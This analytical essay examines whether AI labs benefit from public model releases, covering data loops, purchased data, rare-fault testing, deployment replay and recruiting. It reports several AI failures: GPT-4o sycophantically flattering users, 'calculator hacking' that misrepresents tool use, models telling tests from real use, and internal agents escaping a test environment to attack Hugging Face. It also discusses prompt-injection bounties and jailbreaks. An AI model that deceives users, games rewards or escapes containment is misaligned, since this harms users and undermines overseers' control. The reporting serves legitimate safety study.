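The asterisks mark values at which the data stock is steady. θ measures how strongly customers prefer a more capable model. If one developer gets 1% ahead in capability, its share of usage rises by θ(1 − 1/*N*) per cent. The next factor, γ(1 − α), is the effect of the resulting data on capability. Here α is the contribution of computing power, and γ is above 1 if doubling all the inputs more than doubles the result. On the right, δ₂ represents whatever narrows the gap between developers. If the left side is larger, one developer ends up with the whole market. If it is smaller, the lead fades and several developers survive.

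Zhang and Zhang set *N* at 4, θ at 2.5, γ at 1.3, α at 0.35 and δ₂ at 0.6. The first factor equals 1, because a steady stock is by definition ηQ/μ. The second is 1.875 and the third is 0.845, so the left side of the condition is about 1.58. This is far above 0.6, so the market should tip, yet they describe these settings as stable. They also conclude that the ratio of η to μ determines the outcome, although both cancel out of the condition once the stock is steady.

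Another problem is that elsewhere in the paper, δ₂ is a penalty that makes a lagging developer's model lose value faster, which contributes to what Zhang and Zhang call a "death spiral". A penalty on laggards widens the gap between developers, so it can't also be what keeps them close together.

The threshold therefore can't be used as a forecast, but the condition still helps identify what one would need to measure, which is how much data improve a model and how strongly customers respond. For user data, 0.845 is almost certainly too high, because everything other than computing power is counted as data, including algorithms and web text. If user logs accounted for 5% of capability instead of 65%, the left side would fall to 0.12 and the market would stay stable. The 5% is a guess, but Cursor's coding agent got most of its skill from its base model and simulated tasks, which suggests that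 the share is small.

### What the next million examples add

Models often improve with data along a power law, which means that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by the same proportion. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of tasks when its developer has 10 million useful examples, and that

$$\text{error rate} = 10\% \times \left(\frac{D}{10\text{ million}}\right)^{-0.1}.$$

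| Useful examples | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 10.7% |
| 10 million | 10.0% |
| 20 million | 9.3% |
| 100 million | 7.9% |
| 10 billion | 5.0% |

A developer with twice as many users as its rival would have an error rate of 10.0%, compared with the rival's 10.7%. If it stopped collecting data for six months, its error rate would rise to 10.6% as its existing data became outdated. Halving the error rate would take about a thousand times as much data, which no lab could get by adding users.

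These results depend heavily on the exponent. At 0.3 instead of 0.1, the rival with half the users would make mistakes on 12.3% of tasks, a gap that customers might notice. Published experiments give only hints about the true value. *Reinforcement Learning*, a guide on DAIR.AI's teaching site, summarises a study of training on human feedback. More data, and more varied data, kept improving the reward model that scored the answers, but the chatbot trained with those scores gained little after the early stages, however much data the researchers added. Covering more kinds of request also helped the reward model more than collecting extra answers to each one. This modestly supports seeking a broad public, more for its variety than its size.

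### Google's clicks and Bing's

Web search is the closest precedent that has been measured, because regulators have long suspected that Google's records of searches and clicks keep it ahead. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026, first circulated in January 2025), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues estimated how much data improve a search engine and how much users care about the improvement.

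To estimate the effect of data, they used internal logs from Microsoft's Bing. For queries that were new to Bing, they tracked how often people clicked on the top result as searches for the same query accumulated. The click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of searches. Their estimates imply a gain of 6.1 percentage points from a query's first search to its 5,000th, or roughly half a point for each doubling. Google's share of US desktop search is about eight times Bing's. With Google's data, Bing's average click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

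To measure how quality affects users, they ran a field experiment with 2,354 people in the United States. They offered some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. These people rated Bing's quality lower, but Bing's market share among them was only 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as nine points.

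Allcott and colleagues then simulated a rule forcing Google to share its data, and Google's market share stayed at 88.9%. When they instead removed inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality, Bing's share rose from 11% to 24%. Most Google users had never properly tried Bing. Among those who were paid to switch and weren't shown a worse version of Bing, a third kept using it afterwards. Google's users therefore gave it a large advantage, but mainly through habit and familiarity and much less through data. The researchers call the data estimates more speculative than the rest because they are based only on new queries and extrapolated to popular ones.

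The analogy between search engines and language models fails in several respects. A search engine learns largely which page suits which query, whereas a language model generalises, so a correction to one spreadsheet formula may help with many others, which could make each example more valuable. When Allcott and colleagues allowed for learning across queries, however, their results for search hardly changed. Customers may also respond more to quality. A firm choosing a model for its programmers can try several on its own code and switch if another does better, which few people do with search engines. But an AI lab can pay experts or build simulations instead of relying on user data, whereas Bing has no good substitute for Google's clicks. The finding of diminishing returns probably applies to language models too, but the finding that users barely react to quality probably doesn't, at least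 for business customers.

AI assistants also remember things about their users. *The Memory Wars* (2025) argues that an assistant's stored knowledge of a person keeps that person from leaving and leads to a winner-take-all market. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disagrees, arguing that there is no "data gravity" at the level of general-purpose models and that lasting advantages come from particular deployments, such as a hospital's or a law firm's. The two papers are partly discussing different advantages, since a memory of someone's allergies makes the assistant better for that person and harder to give up but doesn't improve the next model's general ability. The training method that Kleine Buening and colleagues devised for learning from follow-up messages can also adapt a model to one user over time. A lab needs a popular product to keep users in these ways, but that product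 doesn't necessarily need to include the lab's strongest model.

### Learning from published weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up most usage logs but can learn from what outsiders build. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to estimate how much this is worth. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They counted how many developers had built on each model using data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They also scored each model's openness based on its weights, its licence and what its owner disclosed about the training data.

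In 62 pairs of successive models, having a hundred more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model. This is a large effect, since quality ranged from 0 to 1 with a median of 0.17. However, the result is significant only at the 10% level, and owners of popular models may simply have invested more in their next one.

Jamison and Yu then asked what would make the owners' choices worthwhile. Openness is costly because rivals can copy the model and customers can run it without paying its owner. They assumed that each owner chooses the level of openness at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in, now and in the future. The short-term benefits covered less than half of the cost. They attributed the rest to later gains, which come when outsiders' work improves the owner's next model and that model attracts more developers.

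This is an inference from the owners' behaviour, not a measurement of learning. If Meta published its models for prestige, or to hurt competitors that sell theirs, the estimate of future value would also reflect that motive. The calculation is also inconsistent. To estimate the costs, Jamison and Yu fixed the short-term value of each adopter at 2.5, but their next step put it at 0.03. They report that a procedure for reconciling the two values was numerically unstable.

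The result transfers only partly to hosted models, which the study leaves out. Outsiders can publish altered versions of an open model, along with their methods and data, and both the owner and its rivals can study them. The owner of a hosted model gets private logs instead. It also collects payment from the first day, so it relies less on later learning to justify the release. More openness brought in more developers for most models, but the estimated effect was negative for models near the frontier, those scoring above about 0.43. Jamison and Yu explain Meta's openness mainly by future value, but Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights.

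### Data a lab can't use

Developers that host their own models don't keep everything their users produce. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a market in which one company develops a model and another builds a product on it. The second company sees how people respond and learns to adapt the model more cheaply. This can tie it to the developer, because some of what it has learned applies only to that model. The developer then gets a loyal customer, but its model doesn't improve. If the product company can reuse its experience with a rival's model, the developer has a harder time keeping that customer. Cursor is one such product company, and it, rather than Moonshot AI, holds the records of how programmers use Composer 2.

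Contracts exclude much of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, including data from companies that use the models through an API. This excludes some of the records a lab would most like to have. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data to AI labs, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that "the clearest picture of that work lives inside enterprises", meaning economically valuable work. He is advertising Mercor's services to those enterprises, but the point is plausible. For example, a lab can see a student's questions about contract law more easily than a law firm's contracts.

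Consumers can also refuse to let labs train on their conversations. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches this off. Until 2025 Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer conversations by default. In August of that year it announced that users of its free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to allow this. For those who agreed, it extended the time it keeps their conversations from 30 days to five years. The change suggests that Anthropic, a lab known for its caution about privacy, considered the data valuable.

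European Union privacy law also requires developers to have a legal basis for training on personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to the people concerned, and it lets people object or ask for deletion. Removing a conversation's influence from a trained model is much harder than deleting the conversation from a database, so developers have a reason to filter out personal data before training, which lowers η.

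In the earlier example, suppose 400 million of the billion monthly conversations came from businesses and 30% of the remaining users opted out. The lab could then use 420 million conversations a month. Its stock would level off at 4.2 million examples instead of 10 million, and under the illustrative power law its error rate would be 10.9% instead of 10.0%. The lab would also have almost no examples of some kinds of professional work, which is a more serious loss that the average error rate doesn't show.

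### What labs buy and build instead

Labs fill part of this gap by paying professionals. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature, follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her job to ChatGPT. On her first project for Mercor, she and several hundred others invented questions that people might ask a chatbot, wrote ideal answers and listed detailed criteria for what made each answer ideal. One task took hours. A lab can use these criteria to grade a model's attempts in training, something like an automatic test for work that has no right answer. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria.

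Katya's second project was to grade real people's conversations with a chatbot. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Paid graders can turn conversations in which the user gave no clear reaction into usable examples, so paid grading can add to the value of user data as well as substitute for it.

AI developers spend large sums on data from outside firms. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that, roughly $560 million, came from companies that develop general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. The six largest Chinese labs together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms,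 according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which cites Forbes.

Labs can also buy records of user behaviour from other companies. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data market, describes the founder of a profitable AI app who asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice and was told to sell data instead of making products. Sellers can get 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of user behaviour, and about 10,000 yuan for a full trace of someone doing a piece of work.

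These prices give a rough estimate of what user data are worth. At the Chinese prices, enough behaviour records to match the 50,000 examples in Tencent's main training set would cost about $7 million to $22 million. Recruiters for AI labs advertise $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). If each example took a lawyer two hours, 50,000 of them would cost $40 million. Model developers paid Mercor about fourteen times that in six months. So if a lab can buy an adequate substitute, the data from a release save it perhaps tens of millions of dollars on a training set of this size. That saving is useful, but it seems unlikely to determine whether a lab launches a frontier model.

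Bought data have drawbacks. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a lab that buys from it may get little that its rivals can't get too, whereas no rival has the lab's own user logs. Quality also varies. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese labs have begun testing whether purchased data improve their models and blacklisting suppliers whose data are poor. Buying data can also create security risks, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach in March 2026.

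Simulated environments avoid some of these problems. An environment is a copy of a website or a piece of software, together with tasks and a program that checks the result. The new model can practise in it before anyone outside the lab has used the model, and because the model generates the data itself, they are on-policy, unlike old logs. Labs outsource much of the work of building the copies because it is slow and routine, according to SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science*. *Silicon Valley Drives $1B Surge in AI Training Environments* reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

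The quality of a training environment depends on its checks. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks with automatic tests, after an inspection of 138 tasks found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A model trained on faulty tasks like these can lose reward for a correct solution.

Labs can add simulated users to an environment. These are cheap and always available, but Cursor found that they introduce errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that real feedback contains information that language models don't pick up. If so, simulated users will tend to leave out the information that makes real users' feedback valuable. A lab can base simulated users on old logs to make their requests more realistic, but those logs contain no reactions to anything that only the new model can do.

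## Failures that only wide use reveals

A lab that can buy or simulate most of its training data may still need the public to find its models' faults. Some faults are so rare that no test of reasonable size will trigger them. Others appear only when people use a model in ways the lab's staff don't. Running more tests helps find the rare faults but does little to find those the tests were never designed to trigger.

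### Counting clean tests

Suppose a lab runs *n* tests and sees no failure. If each test fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean run one time in twenty satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Drug-safety specialists use the rule when a side effect never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

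After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a lab serving a billion messages a day would have 30,000 failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure. A billion messages a day is a modest assumption for the largest service, since ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026).

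Now imagine that 4,000 employees each send a new model 50 messages a day, or 200,000 in total, while the public sends a billion. The average wait until someone runs into a fault would be:

| How often the fault occurs | Staff | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 messages | 12 hours | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 50 days | 14 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 14 years | 1 day |

Staff take longer than the public to run into a rare fault, but a lab often gives them months. With a release lag of six months, as for GPT-4, these employees would have a 97% chance of encountering a one-in-ten-million fault before launch, but under a 4% chance of encountering a one-in-a-billion fault. The greater volume of public use is therefore not a strong reason by itself to release a model, unless the fault is extremely rare or the lab is in a hurry.

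Someone also has to notice the fault and report it. If one in a thousand members of the public who encounter the one-in-ten-million fault report it, the lab gets a report every ten days. If half the employees who encounter it report it, the lab gets one every hundred days. On these assumptions, public use produces only ten times as many reports as employee use, although the fault occurs 5,000 times as often in public use.

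A lab can also learn more from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a model may answer the same request differently each time. A request for a dangerous recipe might fail on the first attempt but succeed once in a thousand attempts. By estimating the probability that each request succeeds, the lab gets information even from tests in which nothing went wrong.

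Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest request's probability of success grows predictably with the number of requests. The negative logarithm of that probability shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests succeeds once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 1.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should succeed about once in 60 attempts.

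One study used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Its forecasts of the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A low forecast gives a lab false confidence. The method worked for increases of up to a thousandfold, such as from 1,000 requests to a million, but a day's traffic is well over a million requests. The method also assumes that the test requests resemble those the public will send.

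### What staff don't do

Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026, and customers experienced them as a decline in quality. Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that neither staff use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first, even though its staff presumably use the product much as customers do.

One change was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all failed to reveal the bug. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, had hidden it from the engineers. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, and has since decided that more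 of its staff should use exactly the version that customers get.

Another change reduced how long the agent thought by default. In Anthropic's tests, this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks. The tests had measured the loss of quality correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged how much its customers would mind.

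The third change was an instruction for the agent to write less. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but after the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and one showed a 3% drop. Claude Opus 4.7 also found the bug in the first change when engineers gave it all the relevant code. So Anthropic could probably have found two of the three problems without customers, although it says users' specific, reproducible reports allowed it to identify and fix them. Two of the changes came before Opus 4.7 and affected only older models, so they are poor evidence of what a lab learns by releasing a stronger model.

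### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. The fault was not rare or limited to unusual users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

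OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. During reinforcement learning, several rewards score each answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

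For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives the flattering answer 2 points more. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and the thumbs reward 20%, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points higher overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

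The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's in-house expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

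The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

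OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and A/B tests look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

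The episode is weaker evidence for wide release than it first appears. OpenAI had already tested the model on a small group of real users and reached the wrong conclusion, because people click on flattery. Ten times as many clicks would have made the result more precise without correcting the error. The full launch added complaints in words, including some from AI experts outside the company. User data had also helped cause the fault that users then exposed. Still, OpenAI gained a new kind of test that it can run on every later model, though it can't learn the same lesson again from the next launch.

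### Bounties and worsening moods

Besides collecting complaints, labs pay people to look for faults, and they search for faults in conversations where nobody reported one.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It pays researchers who show, for example, that text planted by an attacker can hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time, which excludes rare accidents. Bounties are useful for finding weak spots that an attacker could search for and then use repeatedly. A low failure rate on ordinary messages offers little protection against such attacks.

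The public programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, but OpenAI runs private programmes for some of the most dangerous ones. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its whole set of biological safety questions. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies can also offer bounties before release. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack safeguards that the company had not yet deployed publicly.

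The public may still find failures that selected testers miss. Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that people quickly got past the guardrails meant to stop the newly released model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic now accepts reports of such jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws.

Most users who run into a fault aren't looking for one, and many never report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for such faults. AI models read past conversations and look for signs that the user was becoming upset or discouraged. They then judge whether ChatGPT caused this, and group similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour.

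In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The mistake surfaced only when the user ran the macro and came back annoyed. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. A test that graded only the first reply could have missed both mistakes.

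This search would probably be worse at finding sycophancy than at finding lost spreadsheet rows, because a user who enjoys being flattered may not become upset. However, its judges improve as models do. GPT-5 was better at this work than the older o3, which was better than o1. A lab could therefore use a strong unreleased model to find faults in conversations with a weaker public one.

Privacy protections limit which conversations engineers can examine. OpenAI searches only the conversations of users whose settings let it use their data to improve models. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's explanation that its privacy controls slowed the investigation of three bugs that degraded Claude in 2025. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they couldn't easily examine the ones they needed to reproduce the bugs.

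### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI also uses its logs to predict how an unreleased model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of users' messages to an older model, along with the conversation before each one. They discard the old model's replies and have the new model write its own. AI auditors then look for new kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, while other AI graders count the known kinds. The resulting rates are forecasts, which the researchers check after launch by running the same graders on real conversations.

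The team tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from people who allowed it, with identifying information removed. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, a forecast off by that much would have been about 15 or 7.

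Replay was especially good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which were built from earlier models' failures, in 13 cases where a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 cases and the usual tests in 7.

Replay's average score was no better than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common in GPT-5.4 as in the previous model. Replay came closer to the actual rate on 11 of the 20 kinds, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. It is therefore more useful for warning that a rate is about to change than for estimating a stable one.

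Replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service, which they expect to be able to fix. In hindsight, replay would have exposed calculator hacking before the launch of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. This result is encouraging, but it concerns only one fault, and a fairly common one.

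Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently because of it. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 99% or more of the traditional tests as tests. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

Replays can still miss rare faults. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The sample also leaves out business accounts and conversations with attached files. And because every conversation began with an older model, the replay can miss new things people do after they discover what the new model can do.

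Even so, replay lowers the marginal benefit of release, because the user conversations it requires can come from a model already on sale. Williams and colleagues got useful results even with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. A lab with no product could therefore run a rough version of the same test.

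Replay can also be done before staff use a model. The team took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the final stretch of each. Another model simulated the responses of files and programs, so that GPT-5.5 couldn't damage real systems. When a separate model tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In these tests, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, which OpenAI learned without giving the model to anyone.

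### Serious faults found without a release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing internally had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Neither the test nor the discovery depended on a public launch. OpenAI's long-running model had also made its stray GitHub post during an internal trial.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company cited both the incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. It strengthened the isolation of its research systems and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI held back its largest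 planned training run for longer, and later reported that it had restarted the run on 28 August. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Ordinary customers would probably not have exposed this fault first, because researchers give agents difficult tasks, long running times and powerful tools before anyone outside the company has the model. Researchers also use agents heavily. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. If agents made ten times as many requests as the staff in the earlier example, the wait for a one-in-ten-million fault would fall from 50 days to 5. But the extra requests would still mostly involve research and code.

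A lab that will never offer a model to the public has little reason to find out how the model responds to a lonely teenager. But some faults found in public use also matter inside the lab. A research agent trained to please might agree with a scientist's mistaken hypothesis, and calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, which can also corrupt experiments. A lab that keeps its models in-house benefits most from reports that reveal a problem with its training methods, and it may get many of these from an older public model.

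Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion from the attack, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. The incident supports him in one respect, since the model harmed another company without being released. But it isn't clear that an earlier public release would have prevented the attack, and releasing a model capable of it could also have helped criminals.

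### When users bear the harm

Members of the public often discover a fault by being harmed by it. If one in a thousand people who encounter a fault reports it, and the lab acts after ten reports, about 10,000 people will have encountered the fault by then. That hardly matters if the model adds an unnecessary paragraph to its answers, but it matters a great deal if the model encourages delusions and destructive ideas, as GPT-4o did according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

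Those users also hadn't agreed to test anything. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* criticised the company for ignoring its own expert testers. Compensating users is also difficult. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits after the problems with Claude Code, but no equivalent remedy exists for someone who followed harmful personal advice.

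OpenAI replies that no set of tests will catch everything. It says it tests extensively before launch for known severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and relies on real use to reveal subtler problems, such as changes in tone. Similarly, some drug side effects are too rare to appear in trials, and regulators still approve drugs because withholding them would also do harm. However, drug trials begin with volunteers who know they are in a test.

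The reply is convincing for faults that no practical test would find. It is much weaker for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had ignored a warning and had no launch test for a problem its staff had already discussed. The case also did not fit the division between severe and subtle risks. A change in tone became a mental-health concern because people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, far more than OpenAI had seen a year earlier.

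The alpha phase that OpenAI planned afterwards partly answers the objection, because volunteers would encounter faults first. A slower rollout would also help. If OpenAI had limited the April update to 1% of its users until that Sunday, about 5 million people could have encountered it instead of up to 500 million, and 5 million would probably have been enough to produce the same complaints.

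## Recruiting and keeping researchers

A launch also reaches people the lab would like to hire. Relatively few researchers and engineers know how to train a frontier model, and they can choose among several rich employers. If a famous product helps attract them, a release could be worthwhile even if the lab learned nothing from its users.

### What candidates learn from a launch

The simplest way a product could help a lab recruit is by making the lab better known. People who use a lab's model every day are likely to think of that lab when they want a new job. This could matter a lot to a little-known start-up, but it can hardly matter to OpenAI. Anyone capable of training a frontier model knew the company long before it launched Astra.

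Working at the lab with the best model carries prestige among other researchers, and a lab can lose that prestige if rivals' public models overtake its own. But researchers also win status through papers and prizes, and a lab can publish an impressive result, such as a mathematical proof, without releasing the model that produced it.

Many researchers want to see people use what they build. Someone who spends a year on a model that the company never releases may be disappointed, even if colleagues rely on it every day.

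A launch can also make researchers richer. Start-ups pay them partly in shares, which investors price according to what they expect the company to earn. A strong new model can raise those expectations, but so can continued sales of an older one.

A strong public model is evidence that a lab has good researchers and plenty of computing power, which candidates can't easily check from outside. Economists call this a costly signal, an act that is credible because it would be too hard for someone without the quality it advertises. But the evidence is about the past, and the researchers who built the model may since have left. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026. A researcher who joined Google that summer to work with the people behind Gemini would not have been able to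 work with him.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

There is no good estimate of how much a model launch helps with hiring. The closest measurement of what scientists will trade for recognition comes from biology. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists looking for permanent research jobs, most of them finishing postdocs. He kept the 66 who had at least two research offers, with 166 offers in total, and asked about the salary and conditions of each offer.

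Several offers to one person are useful because better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. If an economist compares different people, that tendency can hide any trade-off between the two. Stern's basic equation for the offer from employer *j* to scientist *i* was

$$\ln(\text{salary}_{ij}) = a_i + b \cdot \text{publish}_{ij} + \text{error}.$$

The term *aᵢ* captures whatever makes scientist *i* valuable to all employers, and *publish* is 1 if the employer allows publication and 0 if it doesn't. Stern estimated *b* at −0.27. Since *e*^−0.27 is about 0.76, employers that allowed publication offered the same scientist roughly a quarter less than those that didn't. A biologist with a $60,000 offer from an employer that allowed it could expect about $79,000 from one that forbade it. When Stern left out *aᵢ* and compared offers across people, the estimate was 0.03, which showed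 no trade-off between pay and permission to publish.

The estimate rests on very few offers. The salary analysis covered 123 offers, and more than 90% of the jobs allowed publication, so at most about a dozen can have forbidden it. The estimate is also only a correlation. Comparing offers to the same person removes differences between scientists but not between employers, and a firm that forbids publication may pay more because it is more profitable. Without the academic jobs, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant. Stern's other measures also suggest a discount. Among non-academic employers, those that gave scientists the strongest incentives to publish offered about 20% less than those that gave the weakest.

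He found no such discount for good equipment, the closest equivalent to computing power in a biology laboratory. Jobs with cutting-edge equipment paid more in the full sample, but this pattern did not hold when he excluded academic jobs.

An AI lab could afford to forgo even a discount of this size. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't publish full details of how they train their models, earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If Stern's 25% applied to them, each would accept about $88,000 less for the freedom to publish. A lab with a thousand of them would pay about $88 million a year for its secrecy, roughly a sixth of what model developers paid the data seller Mercor in half a year. There is no strong reason to expect the same percentage among AI researchers in 2026 as among biologists in 1999, but the cost would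 have to be many times higher to force a lab to give up its secrecy.

Releasing a model also differs from publishing a paper, which explains a method and names the people who found it. A hosted model usually comes with little explanation of the method, and most customers never learn who built it. A release provides only part of what Stern's biologists seemed willing to accept lower pay for, and a lab could provide most of it by publishing some of the research without releasing the model.

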